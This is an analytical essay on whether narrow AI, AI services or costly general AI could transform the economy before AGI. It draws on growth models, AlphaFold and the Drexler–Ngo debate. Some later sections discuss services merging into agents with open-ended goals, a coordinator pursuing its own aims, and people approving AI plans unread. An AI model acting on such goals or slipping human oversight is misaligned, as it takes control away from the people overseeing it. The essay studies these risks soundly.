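Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that a single technology has ever caused a change as large as the industrial revolution by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have caused such changes, perhaps together with social changes. One scheme they draw on divides the first industrial revolution into two clusters, the move from water power to coal between 1770 and 1800 and the spread of steam through textiles and railways between 1825 and 1850. They also suggest that steam initially drove the revolution, which is hard to reconcile with Crafts's very small estimates of steam's contribution before 1830.

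Calling AI the next general-purpose technology is therefore a weaker claim than calling it transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Garfinkel (2023) distinguishes the two ideas in *The impact of artificial intelligence*. He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies typically bring broad but very gradual economic, military and political change. He considers separately whether AI will also be a "revolutionary technology".

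However, AI may not be a single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe it as a method that leads to a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. Such a cluster might bring about a revolution that steam alone could not. But this depends partly on how people group technologies. If AI gets credit for everything built with machine learning, electricity should get credit for the telephone, radio and the computer, and electricity then starts to look like a revolution too.

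David and Wright raise a similar problem about general-purpose technologies. One list of these technologies runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and even includes the factory system. They doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some items on the list may be parts of deeper breakthroughs. A forecast that "AI" will match the industrial revolution is hard to compare with the historical record until the forecaster says how broadly they define the term.

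### People as the general agents

The industrial revolution shows that a transformation on that scale does not require a general machine. It is much weaker evidence that narrow machines could bring about such a transformation without people, because people supplied the general intelligence throughout.

People invented the machines, and they had to keep inventing. High-pressure steam required better boilers, and engineers made much greater efforts to develop it after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it worked. People also connected the machines to one another and to the rest of the economy. For example, somebody had to understand the electric motor, the product and the building well enough to see that replacing a four-storey mill with a single-storey one would pay. People also ran the machines. In a factory with line shafts, this included filling the oilers every day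 and tightening belts as they stretched.

People had been just as intelligent for thousands of years before 1750 without industrialising, so general intelligence wasn't sufficient for the industrial revolution and can't have been what made the difference. It may still have been necessary, as oxygen is for a fire even though it is rarely the reason one starts.

The industrial revolution may have changed how people used their intelligence. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that its essence was the "invention of a new method of invention", and that productivity did not grow rapidly in the short run. If so, the closest parallel would be AI that makes human researchers better at discovering things, like Karnofsky's example of a system that reads the scientific literature and proposes experiments. Such a system could be quite narrow, because the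 scientists using it would supply the other abilities that research requires. AI that only did one common task cheaply would be more like an early steam engine, with an effect limited by that task's share of the economy.

"Transformation without AGI" can therefore mean two things. In the first, narrow AI works alongside people who choose the problems, combine the tools and handle whatever the tools can't do. The industrial revolution is a strong precedent for this, and people can still do that work. In the second, narrow systems replace people in that role too, for example by designing, building and managing factories together. The industrial revolution is no precedent for this, because no machine then could take over that role.

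Karnofsky's short definition allows either version, so a forecaster who expects transformation before AGI needs only the version that still involves people. But people would probably limit how fast that transformation could happen. Although engineers had described the benefits of electric unit drive by 1901, the economic gains came only once there were enough new buildings and enough people who knew how to design them. Narrow AI could partly ease such a shortage by helping with design and training. But unless it could also decide where each tool belonged and reorganise the work around it, the pace of change would still depend on how quickly people could do so.

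## Could AI that excels in only a few fields transform the world?

AI that excels in only a few fields could transform the world, but it would have to take over a large share of all work, speed up research enough to raise the economy's growth rate, or change who holds power. Just making the work of those fields cheap probably wouldn't be enough, because most fields are a small part of the economy.

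### What one field can add to output

Suppose one sector accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and AI makes its work free. Suppose also that the economy's inputs are strict complements, meaning it needs them in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If the sector's workers and machines can move to other tasks, all of the economy's resources do what 95% of them did before, and output rises to 1/(1 − 0.05) times its earlier level, an increase of about 5.3%. If they can't move, output doesn't rise, because the other sectors can't produce any more than before.

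Inputs can often replace one another to some extent. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in their work on AI and growth, start from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira that uses the Cobb-Douglas formula:

Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

Here Y is output, A is general productivity and each X is the amount of one task. The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive market each equals the task's share of costs. If a sector has a 5% share, a tenfold gain in its productivity multiplies output by 10^0.05, a rise of about 12%. To double the economy's output, the sector would have to become 2^20, or about a million, times as productive.

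Gains of 5.3% or 12% are far smaller than those of the industrial revolution. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, which compounds to nearly a twentyfold rise. At that rate, a 5.3% gain takes less than three years and a 12% gain takes about six.

### Automating a few large occupations

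Narrow AI could have a larger effect by taking over several big occupations, such as driving, bookkeeping and customer service. To transform the economy this way, it would have to do the work at an acceptable cost, and the occupations it took over would have to make up a large share of the economy. The remaining work must also not become a bottleneck that limits total output however cheap everything else becomes.

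Whole occupations are harder to automate than they look. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable.

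Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, makes the best-known case for a small effect. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in productivity is roughly:

share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

An average saving of 20% on 5% of tasks, for example, gives 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. This is close to Acemoglu's estimate for the United States. According to MIT Sloan, he expected in the original working paper that AI would be able to do about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years and would raise GDP by about 1%.

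Other economists have reached larger figures by changing the inputs. Aghion and Bunel put AI's contribution to productivity growth at 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Acemoglu. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and estimates that generative AI could automate at least half of the activities in about 42% of current jobs. That figure isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's 5%, because firms won't find it profitable to automate everything they could. Even 0.7 points a year would raise productivity by only about 7% over a decade.

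Acemoglu's method works only if AI's effects come from doing particular tasks better or more cheaply. Its results are therefore good evidence about office software but much weaker evidence about AI that discovers a new source of energy.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, consider a more extreme case, in which AI does a fixed set of tasks with infinite productivity. They describe tasks as "weak links", because the scarcest ones limit total output, much as the weakest link limits a chain. If the automated tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of:

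(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is 0 for strict complements and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. The table applies the formula to four shares of GDP and shows what output would be as a multiple of its old level.

| Share of GDP that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
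| 5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software and cognitive work are Jones and Tonetti's own examples. They take cognitive work to be half of what labour earns, which comes to a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, making all of it free raises output by only 19%. (They print 18%, but the formula gives 19%, which is also the figure that Conversable Economist reports from the published version of Jones's essay.)

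The formula holds the amount of other work fixed, so it leaves out any gain from office workers becoming nurses or builders. If every freed worker and machine were just as useful elsewhere, the 19% gain would rise to about 78%. That estimate is too high, because many office workers lack the skills for other jobs, but the omission matters more as the share of work that AI automates grows. At 95%, moving resources could multiply output by a further factor of up to 20.

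Karnofsky's test of half the world's wages also has a gap, because AI could pass it without raising GDP dramatically. In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI does half of all paid work, measured by wages, for free, and GDP rises by only about as much as it ordinarily does in nine years. This could still be an enormous upheaval, because half of all wages would be at stake, but most of the change would be in who gets the income.

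Everything here is sensitive to σ. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an estimate in which people could do about 34% of tasks remotely and AI multiplies the remote workforce by a thousand. Output rises 1.5 to 3 times if σ is 0.5 and 300 times if σ is 10. Barnett based the higher value of σ on the pandemic, when a lot of in-person work moved online. This seems a poor guide, because meetings that moved online never had to be in person, so they tell us little about whether online work can replace laying a floor.

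The history of computing suggests a low σ. Desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet in Jones's charts information technology still earns only around 4% of US output. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), an improvement of that size with a 4% share would have doubled incomes, since (10^8)^0.04 is about 2.1. That would be about three-quarters of the growth in US income per person over fifty years. Raw computing power overstates how much useful work computers do, but a contribution that large is still hard to believe. If σ is below 1, the share of spending that goes on computing shrinks as computing gets cheaper, so each further improvement matters less.

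Jones and Tonetti also estimate that US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. This suggests that most growth comes from machines taking on new tasks, which weakens the case that narrow AI could transform the world. The figure is uncertain, though. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate how much automation had taken place, and the loss falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. They call the March 2026 version of their paper preliminary.

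### Faster science

Research can affect the economy more than most work because it can raise the growth rate. A one-off gain of 5% leaves an economy 5% richer, whereas raising growth from 2% to 3% a year leaves it about 63% richer after fifty years than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. This is why Benjamin Jones argues in *AI in Research & Development* that AI's most important economic effect may be on research.

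By Crafts's figures, growth in British output per worker roughly tripled between the early and mid-nineteenth century. A similar tripling is a reasonable rough standard for a new industrial revolution. If today's 2% growth rate tripled, incomes would double every 12 years instead of every 35.

To transform the world, AI that excels in only a few fields would have to speed up whichever step is holding research back. Later steps, such as experiments, clinical trials and building factories, would have to keep up, and the discoveries would have to keep coming. A single field might be enough if its product mattered everywhere, as almost free energy would. But even that would give the economy one large jump, and growth would then slow again unless cheap energy made further discoveries easier.

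Electric light, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in the past 150 years, yet none lifted US growth above its long-run rate of about 2%. Charles Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. AI could be another such invention and leave the growth rate unchanged.

People may also remain the weak links in research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, to use an example from Jones, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If a system did one step of research perfectly, the other steps would still limit progress, just as the rest of the economy would limit the gains from free software.

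AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, is a useful test. Biologists used to spend much time and money working out each structure by experiment. In July 2021, they gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight, and DeepMind has since released about 200 million. Yet *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) finds that researchers still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before.

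A study of 5 million publications, patents and protein structures by Innovation Growth Lab (2025) looks more favourable. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures, and that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as typical structural biology work. DeepMind supported the study, though Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in science AlphaFold 2* states that the group kept full control of the methods and analysis.

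Both findings could be true. If a fifth of structural biologists used AlphaFold and each submitted 40% more structures, the total would rise by only 8%, and by less if the novel structures replaced ordinary ones. The Lab measured associations, so the most productive laboratories may simply have been the quickest to adopt AlphaFold.

People may know far more about proteins because of AlphaFold even if the rate of experiments has stayed flat, since a good prediction saves a biologist from having to do the experiment. Transforming medicine, however, would require new treatments, and research cited in a clinical article may still be far from producing one. AlphaFold has made one step of biology much cheaper, but there is no sign yet that it has raised the growth rate of anything as large as an economy.

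### Surveillance and weapons

AI for surveillance or war could change the world while barely changing GDP. In a country of 50 million people, if one officer can follow the calls and messages of ten people, watching everybody would take five million officers, which hardly any government could afford. If AI did the monitoring, the government would need only enough officers to act on what the AI found.

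A change like this would have to be lasting and widespread to match the industrial revolution. A government that can never lose power might qualify if its country is large enough to shape how most of humanity lives, but a dictator staying in office ten years longer would not.

Whoever had the system would probably also need a lead that rivals couldn't soon close. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a single AI far ahead of the others in military and security coding could destabilise the balance of power. He worries much less about many firms selling similar abilities to most customers. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, since the United States was the only country with them for just four years.

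Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can do great damage. In the earlier example of a sector with 5% of costs, if σ is 0.5, making the sector's work free adds about 5% to the economy's output, while cutting that work by 90% reduces output by about 31%. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help somebody hack the financial system, even if it couldn't run a bank. Whether such an attack amounted to a transition or only a disaster would depend on how well people recovered.

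### Do gains in mathematics and coding carry over?

Much of the excitement about AI in 2026 concerns mathematics and coding. If AI improved only in these fields, the direct effect on economic output would be small, because software is about 2% of US GDP and the world spends far less on mathematics. The bigger question is whether a system that excels at both can quickly learn to do other things.

Hanson doubts that AI could transform the world by excelling in only a few fields. People who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard subjects well, so a country might sensibly pick its best mathematics students for its most important jobs. But a country that mainly taught mathematics and tried to live by selling mathematical advice would not get rich. There is too little demand for the advice, and Hanson thinks mathematics doesn't raise productivity in other professions enough to make up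 for it.

People disagree about this partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. If it consists of a few general ways of learning, a system that masters them should learn almost everything more easily. Hanson bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, which helps them use the many particular skills that people have built up and passed on. If he is right, an AI that was brilliant at mathematics would still have to learn accountancy, nursing and farming more or less separately. He thinks that even an explosive improvement in AI's mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through most of the world economy.

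He also notes a common explanation for AI's much faster progress in these fields, which is that results are easier to check. A program either passes its tests or fails them. Nobody can score a morning of teaching kindergarten that quickly, and AI developers can't repeat it a million times.

Even in mathematics, checking can be slow. One reader replied to Hanson that professional mathematicians seem reluctant to accept AI-generated proofs without understanding and verifying them, and asked how long they would take to evaluate even a tenth of the results if AI produced thousands of important ones. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem matches what mathematicians meant. Even after a theorem has been verified, it may have no practical use for a century.

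Hanson also offers evidence from the labour market. He says economists would expect programmers' total wages to rise if AI had made them much more productive overall, but there has been no noticeable rise. This evidence is weak so far. Another reader replied that many software engineers had seen the large benefits of AI agents for only about a year, so most employers hadn't yet completed a round of annual reviews and hiring plans with those benefits in mind.

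Hanson's comparison with a nation of mathematicians works well for ordinary demand. It is less convincing for AI research, because AI that is good at mathematics and coding could help design better AI, while the mathematicians can't redesign their own brains.

### Automating AI research

Many people who disagree with Hanson think AI needs to master only one narrow field, AI research, and would soon master the others. Charles Jones describes a version of this as one of two scenarios for the economy. In it, AI agents first automate most coding. Better algorithms and agents then lead to virtual remote workers, including billions of research assistants that run a hundred times faster than people. These automate most cognitive work and invent better chips and robots, and the robots take over physical work. People usually call the early part of this sequence, in which AI rapidly improves AI, an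 intelligence explosion.

On this view, an AI that excels at coding doesn't have to be good at plumbing if it can build another system that can learn plumbing. Hanson's position implies that the second system would still need a lot of plumbing experience to learn from, which better mathematics wouldn't provide. Which side is right depends largely on how much learning a job relies on general ability rather than practice at that job.

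Recent progress at the AI companies doesn't yet settle the question. According to Hanson, METR reported that Anthropic's rate of improvement on key metrics had recently roughly doubled. Some people read this as the beginning of an intelligence explosion. Hanson lists more ordinary explanations, including a one-time jump, benchmarks reaching their ceiling, and developers optimizing for the metrics. Even a real and lasting acceleration would show only that AI was getting better at the tasks those metrics cover, which may not include much manual work such as plumbing.

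Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar feedback loop, in which automation produces ideas and the ideas produce more automation. Even if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model reaches only about 13% a year by 2040, because people still do some of the tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation. Both forecasts involve AI moving well beyond a few fields.

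If automating AI research quickly leads to everything else, transformation by narrow AI may be only a brief stage on the way to general AI, or may not happen at all. For example, if an automated AI laboratory took three years to produce a general agent, while building new factories and power stations and training staff took twenty, AGI would exist before narrow AI had changed much outside the laboratory. If Hanson is right, the narrow stage could last for decades, long enough for specialised systems to spread into one field after another.

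## Could a collection of AI services do it without a general agent?

A collection of AI services could probably transform the world without a general agent, though a collection able to do any task would itself be AGI on some definitions. An AI service performs a set task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources. A general agent is a single system that pursues open-ended goals across most fields. It is hard to transform an economy with narrow AI mainly because it leaves so much work to people, but a large enough collection of services might leave very little.

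Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gives the most detailed version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he calls it Comprehensive AI Services. He was answering writers who expected advanced AI to be a single agent that rewrites itself until it far surpasses people.

### Drexler's model

Drexler's main example of a service is translation. A superb translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. But its job ends once it has translated the text, so its broad knowledge doesn't give it broad goals. A service's client can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the part that recognises pedestrians provides a service to the part that steers.

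Drexler expects competition to keep services focused, because a translation system that spent computing time on anything other than translation would be slower and cost more. In his summary of Drexler's report, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) compares this to designing vehicles. Engineers build a racing car for speed or a bus for carrying passengers, not a "generally capable vehicle".

Services also separate learning from doing. A human translator learns on the job, but a company can gather data from millions of translations, train a new version of its system and release it as a fixed product. The product needn't learn while it works, which makes it easier to test because it doesn't change between releases.

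The next step is to automate AI research. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can gradually take over AI research, which consists of such tasks. By 2017, researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training methods, although people still had to define the search space. As services take over more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next.

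If this went fast enough, it would be an intelligence explosion. Services would help design better services, without any system having to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks a self-improving agent would be harder to build, because its makers would have to put all the same research abilities into a single system. In his model, people gradually stop doing the technical work and spend their time describing what they want and judging the results.

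However many services exist, somebody will eventually want something that none of them does. The collection can handle this if one of its services builds new services, perhaps by training a new system for the task or combining existing ones. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so he regards the whole collection as generally intelligent even if no single service in it is. Shah explains that the "comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" corresponds to the "general" in AGI.

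A collection of AI services could also build agents. Drexler treats agents as one product among many, useful for some jobs but unnecessary for developing AI. He sees little practical reason to order an agent with open-ended goals, because customers want specific tasks done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and services could do these. He still expects somebody to build one unless others prevent it, since so many people dream of it. He also accepts that there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents.

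### Designing a drug through separate services

Other writers had used curing cancer as an example of a goal too broad to give an AI safely, because an agent might pursue it by stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research is many different jobs, and that it would not be sensible to train one system to do them all as a single task. The table applies his approach to an invented case in which a charity wants a drug for a rare kidney disease.

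| Stage | What the services do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a project | Summarise the research and estimate the cost and chances of several projects | The charity picks one and sets a budget |
| Finding a target | Model the disease and suggest proteins to block, while other services look for flaws in the suggestions | Biologists choose a protein |
| Designing the drug | Propose molecules and predict how well each would work and how toxic it would be | Chemists set the acceptable limits and choose a few candidates |
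| Laboratory and animal tests | Plan experiments, operate laboratory robots and analyse the data | An ethics committee approves the animal work, and scientists check surprising results |
| Trials in patients | Draft the trial plan and watch the data for side effects | Regulators approve the trial, patients consent and doctors supervise |
| Ordinary use | Look for rare side effects in medical records | Doctors prescribe the drug, and regulators can withdraw it |

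None of these services has the job of curing the disease. The one that predicts toxicity produces a list of scores and stops. A service that managed the whole project would need much broader knowledge, but it could still work on one stage at a time and leave the main choices to the charity.

Drexler considers human oversight part of the job here. Law and ethics already require it when researchers experiment on living subjects or treat patients, and AI could make it more effective. For example, one service might explain what a research plan would mean for patients, while another might identify the parts people would most likely object to.

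### Would a single system do better?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler at length, doubts that separate services could compete. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

Many tasks don't divide neatly among separate services. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand an idea while another wrote the essay about it. He accepts AI with separate parts, but he objects to requiring that people choose those parts, or even understand them, because people don't know how the best systems should work inside.

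Machine learning gave him some evidence for this. Systems trained "end to end", which learn a whole task at once, were already beating systems assembled from separately designed parts. Shah draws the same lesson from image recognition and language processing. He expected services to arrive first, since they need less computing power, but a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

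Ngo also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A lawyer and a nurse both need language, memory and common sense. If many services needed the same faculties, building each service separately would be wasteful, and a unified system could pick up new tasks without retraining.

Drexler replied in emails that Shah quotes. He thinks single agents only seem simpler and more efficient because their workings are hidden. An agent that designs aircraft, for instance, still has to work out internally whether the wings will hold. This is a good reply to the claim that an agent avoids the work of specialists, but it doesn't answer Ngo's view that training might divide the work better than engineers would.

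Robin Hanson, the economist who doubts that AI could transform the world by excelling in only a few fields, agrees with Drexler here. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) compares the question to why firms aren't all enormous. A firm tends to make what needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and otherwise does better to buy. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but most scholars today don't think this would happen even without regulation. Hanson suspects that people who expect one unified AI are making the same mistake. He adds that novice programmers also overestimate how easy it is to build large systems without much internal structure.

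The comparison with firms has a weakness. A firm that doubles in size needs more managers, and its head office knows less about what each worker is doing. An AI model is expensive to train, but its owner can then copy it cheaply and use the copies for law, nursing and accounting. That favours teaching one model many skills, whether or not the same model should run a whole business.

Large language models have largely confirmed Ngo's point about shared faculties. Revisiting his model in 2023, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, which makes it rather like the generally capable vehicle in Shah's comparison. Drexler accepted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument about the complexity of general systems, and that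 general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

Drexler still believed his model fitted the facts quite well. Companies were adapting general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions, so a system's general ability made it easier to specialise. The separation of learning from doing also still held, since a language model can learn from text without acting in the world and then work without learning. Ngo and Shah were therefore closer to the truth about how AI would acquire its skills, and Drexler about how people would use it, at least at first.

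### Would tools turn into agents?

Even if services can match a single agent's skills, competition may push people to let them act alone. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued that AI tools that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise, if only because waiting for a person takes time.

How much time human decisions and approvals add depends on the field. Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 95 writing and testing code and 5 making decisions and approving the results. If AI does the writing and testing a hundred times faster, the project takes 5.95 hours, and people still account for 5 of them. A rival that skips the human decisions and approvals finishes in 0.95 hours, about a sixth of the time.

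Now suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: six years of waiting to see how patients respond, three and a half of research, and half a year of human decisions. If AI speeds up the research a hundredfold, the total falls to about six and a half years. Taking people out of the decisions would then save only about 8% of the remaining time. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the pressure to remove people will be strongest where the work is entirely digital.

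Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, considered the same problem for curing cancer. He guessed that human checks might delay a cure by hours or months, compared with an agent working alone. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

Drexler accepts that the need for speed will lead people to hand quick tactical decisions to AI, such as steering a missile or trading shares. He expects them to keep the strategic decisions, because strategy is less urgent, the stakes are higher, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. American nuclear strategy, for example, took years of planning but allows a very fast response. Drexler thinks senior decision-makers will want to keep their authority and can do so without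 falling behind.

Ngo is less confident. He sees no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice. The services that advised her and carried out her decisions might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and takes it more seriously than other ways AI might go wrong.

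Drexler's argument seems strongest for people who are hard to replace, such as heads of government. It seems weaker for chief executives, because shareholders can dismiss them and customers can move to a faster competitor. People may also keep their authority only in form, as when a manager approves every plan unread while the AI makes the decisions.

A collection of services might also become an agent through the service that coordinates the rest. Ngo thinks this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world to combine many services for unfamiliar tasks, and that carrying out complex plans could take indefinitely long. If the coordinator had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. He guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether a system divided this way could compete.

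In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asks why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the second one internet access. Shah doubts that Drexler would call the result an AGI agent. Nobody would have trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal, and people could still read each plan before it went ahead. The second difference matters only if people take the time to read the plans, which competition discourages.

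Branwen's argument has held up reasonably well so far. Companies now sell AI agents that search the web, write and run code, and use other software without asking for approval at every step. However, most of these agents still work on tasks that a person has set.

### What 2025 and 2026 have shown

The leading AI products of 2025 and 2026 are general models equipped with tools and run in many copies at once. They don't look much like the single mind that Drexler argued against, because one copy may be fixing a bug while another plans a holiday, with no information passing between them. They also aren't the collection of specialists he described, because the same model does both jobs.

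Running more copies of a model mostly adds capacity. If one copy can't do a task, a thousand may fail in the same way. But a group of copies can do some things that no single copy can, because they can have different tools and instructions and can divide up a task that involves more text than one copy can handle at a time.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents that individually fall short of AGI but have general ability together. They acknowledge Drexler's model as a precedent, but focus on the case where nobody designs the patchwork and general ability emerges as agents from different companies hire, instruct and trade with one another.

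In one example, four agents combine their skills to produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent takes the request and divides the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then puts the results together.

This shows that a group can do more than its members, but the group is still far from general intelligence. A single model with access to search, documents and a place to run code could do all four jobs, so the division of labour may only save money. Tomašev and colleagues think cost is a major reason for dividing work this way. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. The software that developers build around a model can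 also make it better in one field and worse in others, which creates specialists even when the underlying models are general.

Specialists can form a patchwork only if they can find and use one another. Tomašev and colleagues therefore emphasize shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents connect to tools and to other agents. General ability might build up slowly as more agents connect, or arrive suddenly if somebody introduced a much better system for dividing up and assigning tasks. Agents could also work without a central coordinator by buying the skills they lack.

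A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Its abilities would belong to the network, so testing each agent separately could miss them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also identifies this gap. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They also suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

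This is all still a hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns a future large-scale network, not the agents in use when they wrote. The need for a patchwork also shrinks as individual models improve. If one model can soon do nearly everything, the patchwork will have little time to become general before the model does. The patchwork is more likely to become general first if single models keep some weakness that other systems can make up for.

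A patchwork would also connect AGI more closely to its effects. A government could build one very capable machine and lock it away, but a patchwork of agents from many companies exists only if people are using them. Tomašev and colleagues expect this kind of AGI to come later if deploying agents remains expensive, because the network would stay sparse. They describe it as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly coordinate and check the work. Much economic change would already have happened by the time such an economy existed, unless one company had assembled the whole collection and kept it private.

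### When does the collection count as AGI?

An incomplete collection of AI services is the clearest case of transformation without AGI. Services might do most of the work in energy, transport and medicine, for example, while people still handled unfamiliar problems and built services for new tasks. This wouldn't be AGI on the usual definitions, but the work left to people could limit how transformative the services were.

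Once a collection of AI services can build a service for any intellectual task, the collection may itself count as AGI, depending on the definition. Drexler's report is subtitled *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, and he writes that people would be inclined to call a pool of AI resources general if together they could do physics and biomedical research, discuss any AI task in conversation, design things like spacecraft and automate the development of better AI. Anyone whose definition allows a collection to be AGI should agree. If such a collection existed before the world was transformed, they would say that AGI came first, though in an unfamiliar form. Someone who requires AGI to be a single system could describe the same events as transformation without AGI.

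Whether a collection of AI services counts as AGI also depends on what people do in it. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a collection that waits for people to choose its goals and approve its plans might not qualify, however wide its range. Tomašev and colleagues allow people inside a patchwork AGI, but only in a weaker sense of the term and only if the AI sets the objectives and hires people for narrow or physical jobs. The kidney drug example wouldn't meet even this weaker standard, because people set the objectives and AI does the narrow jobs.

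Drexler's model therefore makes a better case for transformation before a general *agent* than for transformation before AGI. Even Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, which he defined as a system at least as good as any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. That is a much more demanding standard than matching a typical skilled adult. An AGI that met only the lower standard could exist before services had replaced most of those workers.

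Ngo's reason for expecting such a gap has also become weaker. He thought AI might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents, and other professionals from other records, without learning to reason in general ways. Today, the same model often drafts contracts, writes software and solves mathematical problems. Such a model already has much of the range that AGI requires, and it mainly lacks reliability and particular abilities such as lasting memory. Many copies of it working on bounded tasks could still transform the world before AGI, but only if those weaknesses lasted long enough for the copies to spread through the economy and weren't serious enough to stop them.

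## Could general AI be too costly or too restricted to change the world?

General AI could be too costly or too restricted to change much for a few years, but neither barrier looks likely to last for decades by itself. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, and the main restrictions of 2026 lasted months or covered only a few uses. A longer delay would probably require a lasting shortage of chips and power, a continuing need for people to check the AI's work closely, or a ban that nearly every capable country enforced.

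### When does an AI cost less than a person?

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, compare language models with human experts by the expected cost of one correct answer. If an attempt costs $1 and one in four succeeds, a correct answer costs $4 on average. In most real work, somebody also has to check each attempt. An AI is then cheaper than a person when:

(c + v) / p < w

Here c is the cost of one attempt, v is the cost of checking it, p is the chance that it succeeds, and w is the cost of having a person do the same task. The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure and that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. An employer should therefore pay at most p × w − v for an attempt. This limit is the same if the AI tries only once and a person takes over when it fails.

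Suppose a task takes a person an hour and costs $60. An AI succeeds at it half the time, and checking each attempt takes ten minutes and costs $10. The break-even price for the AI is 0.5 × 60 − 10, or $20 an attempt. At $2 an attempt, a finished task costs $24 on average, compared with $60 for the person. At $2,000 an attempt, the AI costs a hundred times the break-even price.

Cheaper computing doesn't reduce the cost of having people check the AI's work. If checking took half an hour in this example, even a free AI would save nothing. The cost of checking matters most where mistakes are hard to spot, as in a legal opinion or a safety calculation. A general AI might be able to do such work and still not be worth using until it was reliable enough for people to check only a sample.

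### What has happened to prices?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the cost of running models on benchmarks of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. The software engineering estimate uses only 13 price points, and its margin of error includes the possibility of no fall.

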